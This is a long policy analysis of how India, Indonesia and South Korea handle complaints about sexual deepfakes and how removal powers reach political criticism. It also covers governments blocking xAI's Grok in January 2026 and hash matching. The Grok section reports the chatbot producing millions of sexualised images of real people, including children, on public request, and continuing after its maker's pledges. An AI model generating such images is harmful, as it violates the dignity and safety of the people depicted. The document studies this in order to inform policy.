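The rule in Brazil's 2014 internet law is closest to India's because the victim's own notice triggers the platform's liability. For most other content, the law required a court order until the Supreme Court weakened that requirement in 2025. The exception for intimate images refers to private scenes of nudity or sexual acts, and a platform could argue that no such scene took place when software invented the body. India's rule avoids that argument because it refers to morphed images.

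Singapore's Commission can also give directions to the person who posted the image, and victims can sue both posters and platforms. This fits a city-state with a well-resourced regulator, and a platform being foreign matters less if the poster lives in Singapore. Malaysia's priorities are harder to justify, since its priority list includes fake investment advertisements but not fake nudes of adults.

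### What platforms do with complaints

In 2024, University of Michigan researchers tested X's report forms by posting 50 AI-generated nude images and reporting 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright violations. X removed all the images reported as copyright violations within about a day. After more than three weeks, it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

The experiment was small and covered one platform. The faces did not belong to real people, so X could not have confirmed a victim's complaint even if it had tried. But the images in the two groups were similar, so their content is unlikely to explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that American copyright law makes safe harbour depend on prompt removal after a notice, while no federal law did the same for intimate images at the time. This is good evidence for India's choice to tie safe harbour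 to the victim's complaint. It also suggests that a victim who took the original photo herself might do better by reporting a fake as a copyright violation. She would have to give her name and contact details, though, and the platform may pass them on to the person who posted the fake.

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Many of the platforms that victims in Seoul or Delhi complain to are American, so those victims may benefit too if the platforms use the same reporting system everywhere.

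Official figures include less about removal times. India requires its largest platforms to publish monthly reports on the complaints they receive and the action they take, but not on how long each removal took, so outsiders can't use the reports to check whether platforms meet the two-hour limit. *26 Ribu Konten Pornografi Anak* (Prayoga, 2026) reports that Komdigi handled 26,869 items of child pornography between October 2024 and November 2026, or about a thousand a month. That count excludes images of adults, and it doesn't show how many items came down within four hours. The minister, Meutya Hafid, complained that platforms follow their own community guidelines instead of Indonesian law, which suggests that they resist some requests.

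In South Korea, Kim's statement that overseas sites rarely comply seems to conflict with the Commission's own results. Foreign operators voluntarily removed more than 47,000 items in spring 2026. In September 2024, after years of ignoring South Korean authorities, Telegram deleted 25 items at the Commission's request and apologised. The likely explanation is that Kim was talking about sites that exist to distribute this material, while the voluntary removals came from companies with ordinary users and a reputation to protect. If so, faster procedures would help most with mainstream platforms, and South Korea's problem with illegal sites needs other tools, such as seizing their income.

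### How long the three posted images could stay up

In the earlier example, a man posted three fakes of a fellow student to a Telegram group. Suppose she finds them, saves the evidence and reports them at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

| Country | Her quickest formal route | Time allowed after her report | If Telegram does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Complaint to Telegram | 2 hours | An appeal of about 30 days, or an official notice with a 3-hour limit |
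| Indonesia | Complaint to Komdigi | The ministry's check, then up to 48 hours | Warnings and a fine |
| South Korea | Complaint to the Standards Commission | About 24 hours for a decision, then no fixed limit | Blocking, which cannot target one group |

In India the images should be gone by 11 a.m. on Monday. In Indonesia, if Komdigi needs three hours to verify her report, Telegram has until noon on Tuesday to answer the notice and until noon on Wednesday to obey the order, 51 hours after she complained. In South Korea the Commission should decide by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, but removal then depends on Telegram. She could also report the images directly to Telegram in Indonesia and South Korea, and it might delete them within minutes. If it did nothing, she would have to rely on these procedures.

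These are legal limits and targets, and actual times could be very different. X took ten days in the Indonesian case, and a complaint to the Commission could have waited months during the gap in its work. Removal within two hours in India is least certain where a platform does not fear an Indian court. I would still expect the Indian student to be best placed if the images were on a large platform with staff and revenue in India. If they had already reached an illegal foreign site, she would probably be better off in South Korea, where a support centre would keep asking for their deletion and the Commission could have the whole site blocked.

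No removal procedure reaches the nine images that the man kept on his laptop, because no platform hosts them.

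## Limiting the use of removal powers against other speech

Komdigi uses the same system, SAMAN, and the same threat of fines to order the deletion of fake nudes and of posts that it thinks disturb the public. India's three-hour limit applies to official orders under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order, according to *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026). Few people would object to officials having a fake nude removed within hours, so sexual abuse is a persuasive reason to create powers that officials can then use against other speech.

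SAMAN made an existing power quicker to use and more expensive for platforms to resist. Article 40(2b) of the ITE Law already let the government cut access to unlawful information or order platforms to do so. Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026) reports that in June 2025, before SAMAN was extended to all prohibited content, several X accounts received notices that their posts criticising the government violated the law.

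### Removals of criticism in Indonesia

On 12 November 2026, Remotivi and the Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet), a digital rights group, released a list of 127 social media items that platforms had restricted or removed. They attributed 94 to requests from Komdigi and 33 to platforms applying their own rules. Alfianto (2026) reported in *127 Konten Kritis Dibatasi di Medsos, 74 % Dikaitkan dengan Permintaan Komdigi* that the most common topics were criticism of President Prabowo Subianto and criticism of officials and the government, with 32 items each. These two topics make up about half the list, but the topic counts cover all 127 items, so they do not show how many of the 94 items attributed to Komdigi requests were criticism.

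Two X users who had criticised the president for being slow to put out forest fires received notices citing a Komdigi request, as did someone who had mourned the animals in a fire at Way Kambas, a national park in Sumatra. In 2025, according to Global Press Journal, the ministry demanded that the history outlet Neohistoria Indonesia take down a post about the mass rapes of 1998. The outlet had published similar content on Facebook in 2020 without receiving any demand. The public accepts the ministry's removal power partly as a way to protect women from sexual abuse, but in this case the ministry used it against a post documenting sexual violence against women.

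The groups' data come from a voluntary complaint form, and people who fear the consequences may not fill it in. Platforms also do not always disclose that a request came from Komdigi, so some of the 33 items may belong with the 94. People who think the government has censored them are more likely to report a removal than people who lost a gambling advertisement, so the list cannot show what share of all removals concerns criticism.

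The increase since the previous release is also hard to interpret. The groups had counted 73 items by 8 September, 66 of which they attributed to Komdigi. They had opened their public reporting mechanism only on 17 August, according to *CSO coalition challenges content takedowns under Prabowo*, an alert from EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society. Some of the later reports probably came in because more people knew about the mechanism.

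Komdigi neither accepted nor rejected the figure of 94. Mediodecci Lustarini, a senior official in its digital supervision directorate, described the monitoring as part of public oversight and offered to open the ministry's records for comparison (Alfianto, 2026, *Ramai Pembatasan Konten Kritik, Komdigi Ajak SAFEnet dan Remotivi Cocokkan Data*). She said the ministry could not yet identify the 94 cases and that its own count might be higher or lower, and she did not rule out mistakes. The ministry had already denied that its four-hour rule on disinformation and hate speech was meant to silence the public (Berlian, 2026, *Komdigi Tegaskan Aturan Takedown 4 Jam Bukan untuk Membungkam Masyarakat*).

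SAMAN keeps a record of each request, so the total of 94 should not be difficult to check. As of 14 November, neither the ministry nor the platforms had published their records. Until they do, the notices users received are better evidence than the total, because the notices name Komdigi as the source of the request.

The 94 items that the groups attributed to Komdigi are few compared with the 379,405 that the ministry had blocked on social media since 2025, according to *Distribution of Negative Content on Social Media Blocked by Komdigi in 2025* (Ridwan, 2026). That is about 4,000 blocked items for each one the groups attributed to the ministry, although the periods differ. This suggests that political posts are a tiny part of what the ministry removes. The removals can still do harm, because users who see a few critics receive notices may decide not to post.

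The legal categories give officials wide discretion. The CIPS think tank in Jakarta criticises the broad definition of "negative content" and the lack of guidance on political criticism and satire. In August 2026 an Indonesian court voided the new criminal code's offence of insulting the government (Reuters, *Indonesian activists hail ruling to strike down ban on insulting government*, 2026). But the ministry doesn't need a criminal conviction to order a removal, so it can still treat criticism as content that disturbs the public. The coalition behind the monitoring has asked the Supreme Court to review the 2019 government regulation that it considers the basis for these removals.

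### The Constitutional Court's notice requirement

On 29 September 2026, Indonesia's Constitutional Court partly granted a challenge to Article 40(2b). It held that the government must send a digital or written notice, with reasons, before cutting access to content it considers unlawful. The judges reasoned that notice lets those affected learn the reasons for the action and take legal steps against it, according to Wisesa (2026), in *MK*. In 2021, the court had rejected a similar challenge brought by the journalist Arnoldus Belau and the Alliance of Independent Journalists.

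The requirement addresses a defect in earlier practice, in which notices could be too vague for users to write a useful objection. SAFEnet's *Stop Arbitrary Takedowns* describes an email to a user that cited violations of Indonesian law without identifying the unlawful passage or the legal basis.

Komdigi says it is preparing a notice mechanism, but by mid-November it had not announced rules or a starting date. On 17 November civil society groups asked for an appeal mechanism and more transparency. Two days later another senior official, Fifi Aleyda Yahya, said that the ministry already verifies content with law enforcement agencies, would review any case that people objected to, and would work with platforms to restore access if it found a mistake (Jawa Pos, *Kemkomdigi Mengaku Terbuka Terima Masukan soal Pemblokiran Konten*, 2026). This commitment is welcome, but the ministry would still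 be reviewing its own orders.

The holding covers unlawful content in general, so it presumably applies to fake nudes too. This need not delay their removal much, because the court required notice beforehand, not a hearing, and an automatic message sent a minute earlier would seem to be enough. A longer warning would be harmful because the person who posted the image could save it, repost it elsewhere or delete evidence. The notice should leave out the complainant's name and contact details, and the reasons can be as short as "sexual image of a real person who did not consent".

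### India's Sahyog portal

India has two routes for official removal, with different safeguards. Under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, the central government can block content only on listed grounds, such as national security and public order. It must record its reasons, a committee examines the request, and officials must make reasonable efforts to find and hear the poster or the platform. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), partly because of those safeguards.

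The other route is section 79(3)(b), under which a platform loses safe harbour if it leaves content up after the government notifies it of an unlawful use. The notice is formally only a warning about the platform's own liability, but a company that ignores it risks prosecution over a user's post, so most will delete the post.

The home ministry opened the Sahyog portal in October 2024 so that central and state agencies could send these notices online. X sued in the Karnataka High Court in 2025, arguing that the portal let many officials avoid the safeguards of section 69A. The court dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. It held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens, and that the 2015 judgment did not govern the newer IT Rules. The judge also wrote that social media needed regulation, especially in cases of offences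 against women. X appealed.

The ruling leaves a gap in judicial control. The Indian citizen who wrote a post has the right to free speech, but officials send the notice only to the platform, which cannot invoke that right under this ruling. A court will therefore hear a free speech claim only if the platform tells the poster about the notice and the poster can afford to sue.

The government tightened the procedure in November 2025. Only senior officials can now issue notices, which must state the legal basis and the exact web address, and a secretary-level official reviews them every month. These changes should stop junior officers from sending vague demands, but the reasons still go to the platform, and the reviewer is a government official.

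Three months later the government cut the time for obeying such notices to three hours. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that deadlines this short leave no time for meaningful human review and push platforms towards automatic removal. The objection is stronger for political posts than for nudes, because a moderator can usually see in a minute that a picture is sexual but may need a lawyer to decide whether a sarcastic post about a riot threatens public order.

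An Indian advocate, Narendra Kumar Goswami, petitioned the Supreme Court for a narrower emergency mechanism covering threats of violence, disclosure of home addresses or children's details, intimate and AI-generated images, and harmful impersonation. Each removal would apply to a specific web address, come with reasons and a time limit, and be subject to legal or judicial supervision. *SC asks Centre to examine representation seeking safeguards against online threats* (IANS, 2026) reported that the court disposed of the petition on 11 August 2026. Chief Justice Surya Kant's bench praised Goswami's account of the problem but said that detection and prevention were matters for experts. It told the government to consider a submission he had sent to three ministries in June and to take whatever measures were required.

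The court did not reject the idea, but it left the decision with the government whose orders the mechanism would have supervised.

### Safeguards in the three countries

South Korea's Standards Commission also has a wide remit. In February 2024 it had platforms and internet providers block copies of an edited clip in which President Yoon Suk Yeol appeared to confess to misgoverning the country, although the clip's original title called it imaginary. But a separate subcommittee handles sexual images, so the Commission's fast electronic review of those images does not depend on its power over political clips.

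| Safeguard | Indonesia: ministry orders | India: official notices | South Korea: Commission requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow categories | No; all prohibited content, including content that disturbs the public | No; anything unlawful under any law | Wide overall, but a separate subcommittee for digital sex crimes |
| Notice and reasons for the poster | Mandatory since September 2026, with no procedure in place by mid-November | Reasons go to the platform only | Usually a chance to comment, with exceptions for urgent cases |
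| Objection | To the ministry | No appeal for the poster; monthly internal review | To the Commission, within 15 days |

In all three countries, a judge normally considers a removal only if somebody sues afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect political speech better, but it would work poorly for fake nudes, which can spread while the court is closed. A reasonable compromise is to require prior approval from a judge for removing political and public-order content, and later review for intimate images.

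Detailed public records would let outsiders see whether officials respect these limits. Meta's *Indonesia*, a page of its transparency reports, lists more than 27 million restricted items, the vast majority of them for gambling. About 24,000 followed reports from Komdigi about gambling and regulated goods. Meta also restricted 51 items on Threads for alleged violations of local laws, but it does not name the laws or the topics, so readers cannot tell whether the items were, for example, scams or criticism of the president. A useful record would give the requesting agency, the legal ground, the type of content, and whether anyone objected and won. For intimate images, it should leave out the web address so that it does not become a directory of the material.

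### A fast track that the depicted person starts

India already has most of a separate fast track, since its two-hour limit starts with the victim's complaint and involves no official. India could abolish the three-hour limit for official notices, or confine it to court orders, without slowing that process. The need to remove fake nudes quickly is therefore a poor argument for a general power to remove content quickly.

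Officials would still need some power over platforms that ignore complaints. A statute could limit that power to sexual images of real people and give it to a body with no other censorship work, much as South Korea's subcommittee works now. The law would have to be narrower than India's rule, which also covers impersonation and morphed images that are not sexual. Under that rule, a minister who appears in a satirical deepfake could demand its removal within two hours.

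The best argument against the fast track is that it makes platforms act on an accusation. Suppose a news site posts genuine footage of a half-naked minister in a lobbyist's hotel room a week before an election, and the minister complains that it is a deepfake. The platform cannot check that claim in two hours. If it removes the footage, restoring it after the vote undoes little of the harm. The University of Michigan experiment on X suggests that companies resist little when a notice exposes them to liability, since X removed every image the researchers reported as a copyright violation.

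The platform does not need to decide whether the footage is real, because real sexual footage published without consent should qualify for removal too. The news site can still report the meeting with the nudity blurred. The law must make clear that the blurred version does not qualify, or the minister could use a complaint about nudity to suppress the story. Complaints could still come from people who are not in the picture, or who sold it willingly and now want it gone. The law could require complainants to sign a statement and penalise deliberate lies, as American copyright law does. Platforms could also keep a copy of what they remove, as Indian platforms must for 180 days, and have a person review the case within a day or two if the poster objects.

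These checks burden genuine victims. A student reporting a fake of herself might have to send identity documents to a foreign company, which she may trust less than she trusts the police. A state-funded support centre like South Korea's could confirm her identity and file the complaint for her, so she would not have to send the platform her documents.

A removal process that requires a complaint also misses women who do not know the images exist. The Standards Commission found 614 items in its 2021 sweep for fakes of K-pop singers, and most of the singers could not have listed them. Officials could keep the power to search for such images if the law limited it to sexual material and gave willing performers an easy way to object. Removing CSAM should not require a complaint.

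Other urgent harms would remain outside the track. Goswami asked the Supreme Court to imagine someone posting a woman's home address with a rape threat at nine in the evening. That post contains no intimate image, but it may put her in more immediate danger than a fake nude would. Legislators will reasonably want to add such cases, and each addition makes the next one easier. Requiring the threatened or depicted person to start the process would limit this expansion better than a list of topics would, because a ministry could not then use the track against a post about forest fires.

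## Blocking a whole AI service: Grok in January 2026

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, an AI chatbot that was generating sexual images. Grok was made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X and had built Grok into it. The blocks went further than removal orders, which apply to images already posted.

### How Grok's image editing spread fakes on X

X users can summon Grok by addressing its account in a public reply, and its answer appears in the same thread. In late December 2025, xAI let Grok edit images this way. With a few words in a single public reply to a woman's photo, someone could now ask for more revealing clothes and have the altered picture appear beneath her post. Previously, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, offenders had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the fake in private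 and then post it somewhere.

Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

Conger and colleagues of The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find images of women and the other to classify those as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million,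 according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The Center's share, 65%, is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a figure between the two, reporting that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire.

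None of these groups could check whether the people depicted had consented, or whether all of them were real. The totals would have included images such as Musk's own bikini picture, so they are too high as estimates of synthetic intimate imagery, but the true number must still have been very large. If only a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million images were fakes of real women who had not consented, Grok posted 180,000 of them in nine days. By comparison, MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, although a video takes more work to make than a picture.

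The figure for children needs similar care. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. The Center extrapolated that number from 101 images in its sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Courts in different countries would also disagree about which sexualised images of children are CSAM.

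### Notices first, then blocks

India acted first. On 2 January its IT ministry wrote to X's chief compliance officer for the country to say that X was not following the Information Technology Act or the IT Rules, as News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026) reported. The ministry demanded a technical audit of Grok and a report within 72 hours. Government sources later said that X had blocked about 3,500 items, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised to prevent such images in future, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026).

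The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). The replies referred to X's user reporting system, which the regulator considered insufficient (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). That judgment was reasonable, because users can report an image only after it is public and somebody has found it, and Grok was making new ones faster than anyone could report them.

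On 8 January X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Two days later Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to The Guardian's *Indonesia blocks Musk's Grok chatbot due to risk of pornographic content* (2026). Komdigi's minister, Meutya Hafid, said the block was meant to protect women, children and the wider public from fake pornography, and the ministry summoned X for an explanation. The ministry's supervision chief, Alexander Sabar, said Grok had no effective safeguards to stop users making pornographic content from photos of Indonesian residents (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, which also quotes Malaysia's official reasons).

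The ministry relied on Article 9 of its 2020 regulation on private electronic systems, according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026). Article 9 requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or disseminate prohibited content. The word "facilitate" is useful because it could cover a chatbot even if the company argues that the chatbot does not host or publish what users ask it to make.

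Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January. Its regulator complained of "obscene", "indecent" and "grossly offensive" images. These terms match section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, so that act was probably the legal basis for the block. The Philippines followed on 16 January. GizGuide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) reported that the country's Department of Information and Communications Technology relied on the Cybercrime Prevention Act. The telecommunications regulator cut access within 24 hours.

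| Country | Blocked | Restored | What the company undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, conditionally | Stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies, a procedure for incidents |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Confirmed that it had put the required security measures in place |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | To remove image manipulation that could create deepfakes, and all pornography |

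When Malaysia blocked Grok, it said the block would stay until effective safeguards were in place. Bernama, the national news agency, reported that the regulator lifted the block after considering X's explanations and "initial confirmation", subject to continued monitoring. Indonesia restored access based on a letter from X Corp. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes Sabar as calling the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatening another block if the ministry found violations.

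Of the three countries, the Philippines received the most specific promise from xAI. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reports that xAI pledged to disable the features that could be used for deepfakes. Philippine agencies also carried out a technical assessment before access returned, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments*. None of the three countries appears to have published a test that Grok had to pass, so outsiders could not judge whether xAI had kept its word.

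### What the blocks covered

Reports differ on what the governments blocked. Indonesia's ministry referred to the Grok service, and Malaysia's regulator to the Grok application. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026) describes that application as the one on X, while AFP reported that Malaysia had suspended the service on both X and xAI.

An internet provider can block Grok's own website or app, but it can't easily single out Grok's account inside X. Unless X agreed to switch the function off for that country, the provider would have to block the whole network, as with a Telegram group. Users can also get around a provider's block with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. The number who did so is unknown.

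On 14 January X announced that it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's public account on the network for images of real people in revealing clothing, but this restriction did not cover Grok's app and website. Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the standalone app still undressed images of real people.

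For those three weeks in Indonesia, X's changes reduced the images that appeared in public, and the provider-level block made it harder to generate them privately. After Indonesia lifted the block on 1 February, it had to rely on the company's promises to limit both.

### Whether the blocks changed Grok

Conger and colleagues report that limiting Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers on 8 January cut the number of images significantly. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok two days later, so the block cannot have caused that fall, although the threat of government action may have.

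The stronger restriction of 14 January came four days after Indonesia's block, but in that time Britain had also acted. Its media regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of qualifying global revenue, and its government said it would criminalise nudification tools. The European Union, France and India were also pressing the company. The possible fine and these markets probably mattered more to X than losing one chatbot in two Southeast Asian countries.

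The limit to paying users and the ban on editing real people into revealing clothing applied on X worldwide. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reported that X also announced location-based blocking, to stop users generating such images where they are illegal. A country whose law clearly prohibits making a sexual fake could expect more protection from this blocking than one whose law doesn't. South Korea and Indonesia are therefore better placed than India and Japan, whose laws largely don't punish merely making a sexual fake of an adult.

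The blocks made the company more responsive. Before them, Malaysia had received an answer about user reports, and journalists who asked xAI for comment received an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies". Afterwards, xAI contacted the Philippine authorities itself, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), and X Corp wrote to Indonesia's minister. India also obtained commitments, without blocking anything, but it had a named compliance officer to write to and could threaten X's safe harbour. X had no office or liaison official in Indonesia as recently as autumn 2025, so Komdigi had fewer ways to make the company respond.

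The best evidence of what happened later comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected about 2 million public Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. About 50,000 of these contained a Grok-generated image that they could analyse. They confirmed that in 1,526 of those 50,000 (3.05%), a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. Excluding 57 cases in which the requester claimed to be the person pictured, the share was 2.94%.

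The 65% and 3% figures do not show a fall, because the Center counted every sexualised picture, including swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so their figure shows that the abuse continued after all the promises but not how much it had declined. Their sample has no breakdown by country, but it included many private individuals, and Indian actors and a Korean pop singer were among the most frequently targeted people.

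It also casts doubt on the Philippine pledge. Grok was still editing pictures of real people on X a month after the authorities in Manila announced that Grok would no longer use "any content manipulation". Either the company meant the pledge to apply only in the Philippines or it did not keep it.

Nine users accounted for about a fifth of the confirmed cases. X had by then restricted Grok's image requests to paying subscribers, so it presumably held payment details for all nine. Closing those accounts would have been an easy way to stop many of the images, and the three governments could have asked for this without blocking anything.

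### Follow-up to December 2026

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the safeguards were also circulating publicly. Indonesia had threatened to block Grok again over this sort of failure, but it does not appear to have done so. Malaysia had appointed solicitors to begin unspecified legal proceedings, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot*, but these do not seem to have produced a public result.

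Western investigations were slower and remain unfinished. The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that it was still undecided and that X's three annual risk reports to the EU had never mentioned Grok. The British regulator concluded in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, and in October it narrowed its case against X to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert.

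The larger financial threat comes from American courts. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, alleging that it gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The company replied that users had deliberately circumvented its protections and that it had promptly tightened them.

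xAI has also tried to shift responsibility to users by suing one of them in July over sexualised images of adults and children, a case covered by Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. That approach depends on giving investigators usable information. The American centre that receives reports of CSAM has said that more than 90% of xAI's referrals are useless because they lack key details.

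### When blocking a service is justified

Blocking a whole service is easiest to defend when one company runs it, regulators can identify the fault and the company can fix it. Grok met all three conditions in January 2026. Only xAI could switch the function off, but a government could block Grok until it did. Malaysia handled this best because it sent notices first, explained why the answers fell short and said what would end the block.

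Blocking a whole service disrupts everyone who uses it for something else. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, only about 2.5% of public Grok conversations included a generated image. The sample covers X rather than the app and dates from after the restrictions, but it suggests that a block mainly interrupts lawful uses such as looking up facts. People in Jakarta could switch to another chatbot for three weeks, so the disruption was tolerable. Blocking all of X would be much harder to justify, because users could not replace their contacts and audiences so easily.

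A ministry that objects to Grok's answers to political questions could block the service and cite pornography as its reason. The safest protection against this is a published test that the company can pass. The British regulator announced in February that its staff would examine Grok on X using their own accounts and devices. A ministry could do the same before restoring access, using photos of adult volunteers, and publish the results. It could also require the company to give independent researchers access to data, which X refused to Fontana and colleagues when they applied in late 2025.

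Blocking is much weaker against the many small services that do nothing except make fakes. Ordinary users lost nothing when South Korea blocked 64 such sites in August 2026, but an operator can reopen at a new address and customers can move to a competitor. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post inviting readers to see a neighbour or "a girl you know" without clothes, and argues that the problem on X goes far beyond Grok. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, describes an earlier audit of 20 paid nudification websites and models on public repositories that people can adapt to a specific person with as few as 20 photographs. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where no internet provider can block it.

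Anyone already making fakes with one of these tools could have continued during Indonesia's block on Grok. The student in the earlier example used a nudification tool and a Telegram group, neither of which required Grok.

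## Stopping copies with hash matching

When a platform deletes a fake nude, it removes only one copy. Anyone who saved the picture can post it again, on the same network or another, and the woman in it has to find it and complain again. South Korea's support centre sends roughly 30 deletion requests for each person it helps, and many of them are probably for copies of pictures its staff have already reported elsewhere.

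Hash matching automates part of this work. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from an image that someone has identified as abusive. Platforms compute the hash of each new upload and compare it with a list of hashes from known abusive images, so they can block a copy without waiting for the victim to find it.

### How software recognises a copy

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, shows whether two files are identical. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. A match is therefore strong evidence that the files are the same, but anyone can avoid one by resaving the picture. Social networks also compress most uploads, so a copy downloaded from one rarely has the same hash as the original.

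Perceptual hashing algorithms give similar codes to images that look alike to a person, even when the files differ, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, a guide to child safety measures for platforms. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best known. Meta released another, PDQ, as free software in 2019.

To compute a PDQ hash, software converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a 64-by-64 grid. It then represents the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shifts between light and dark to fine texture, and keeps the strengths of the 256 broadest patterns. Strengths above the median become 1s and the rest become 0s, which gives a 256-bit code. Resizing a picture mostly affects fine texture, so it changes few of the bits.

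The software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their codes. Meta's own matching software treats 31 or fewer differing bits as a confident match, though a platform can choose another limit. In the earlier example, a man posted three fakes of a fellow student to a Telegram group. Suppose one of the three is already on a list and other people then upload the pictures below. The bit counts are illustrative.

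| New upload | Differing bits | Match at a limit of 31? |
|---|---|---|
| The same fake, resized and saved at lower quality | 6 | Yes |
| The same fake, with a third cropped off and a caption added | 62 | No |
| A new fake made from a different photo of her | 124 | No |

The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. The new fake's hash differs from the listed one in almost as many, although both pictures show the same woman, because PDQ does not compare faces.

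Matches are harder to predict for a second fake made from the same photo. Nudification tools keep the pose and the room, so if the woman takes up only a small part of the frame, both fakes may fall within the matching limit. The original photo, which she posted herself and which breaks no rule, may also match, so a platform that deleted every match without review could remove it.

### False matches

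If the codes were random strings of bits, the chance of two differing in 31 places or fewer would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. But many real pictures share a layout, such as a centred figure against a plain wall, and almost blank images have too little structure to produce meaningful codes. The real rate of false matches is therefore much higher, and it depends on what people upload and how long the list is.

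A low false-match rate can still produce many errors, because almost all uploads are innocent. Suppose a network receives 100 million pictures a day, 100 of which are copies of listed images. Its filter catches 90 of those copies and wrongly flags one in a million of the other pictures. It would flag about 190 pictures a day, and more than half of them would be innocent. If the error rate were one in ten million, it would flag about 100, of which about 10 would be innocent.

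A far larger share of the same filter's matches would be correct on a site where copies are common. If one upload in a thousand were a copy of a listed image, a million uploads would produce about 900 correct matches and one false match. Automatic deletion is therefore easier to defend on a site that specialises in leaked pictures than on a general social network, where a person should check each match before the platform deletes anything or reports anyone to the police.

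Longer lists produce more false matches because each upload is compared with more hashes. Doubling a list roughly doubles the number of false matches if nothing else changes.

### StopNCII and Take It Down

The main international list for adults is StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta and has run since late 2021. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the victim selects a picture on her own phone or computer, which computes the hash. Only the hash leaves the device, and she doesn't have to give a name or an email address. She gets a case number and a PIN to check or withdraw the case. When an upload matches her hash, staff at the platform review it against the platform's rules.

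Anyone over 18, in any country, can use StopNCII if they appear in a nude or sexual image and have the file. The service accepts deepfakes on the same terms.

SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports more than 785,000 cases. The number of images had almost doubled in a year. It passed a million in 2024, an increase of 130%, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online*. These totals measure how many people have asked for protection, not how many uploads platforms have stopped.

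One of the few public figures on the results of hash matching comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Data Phoenix's *Microsoft will partner with StopNCII* reports that the company had acted on 268,899 images by August 2024. That total may include many search results matched by a single hash. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) says that the company has since extended matching to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams, with human review of reported cases and a way to appeal.

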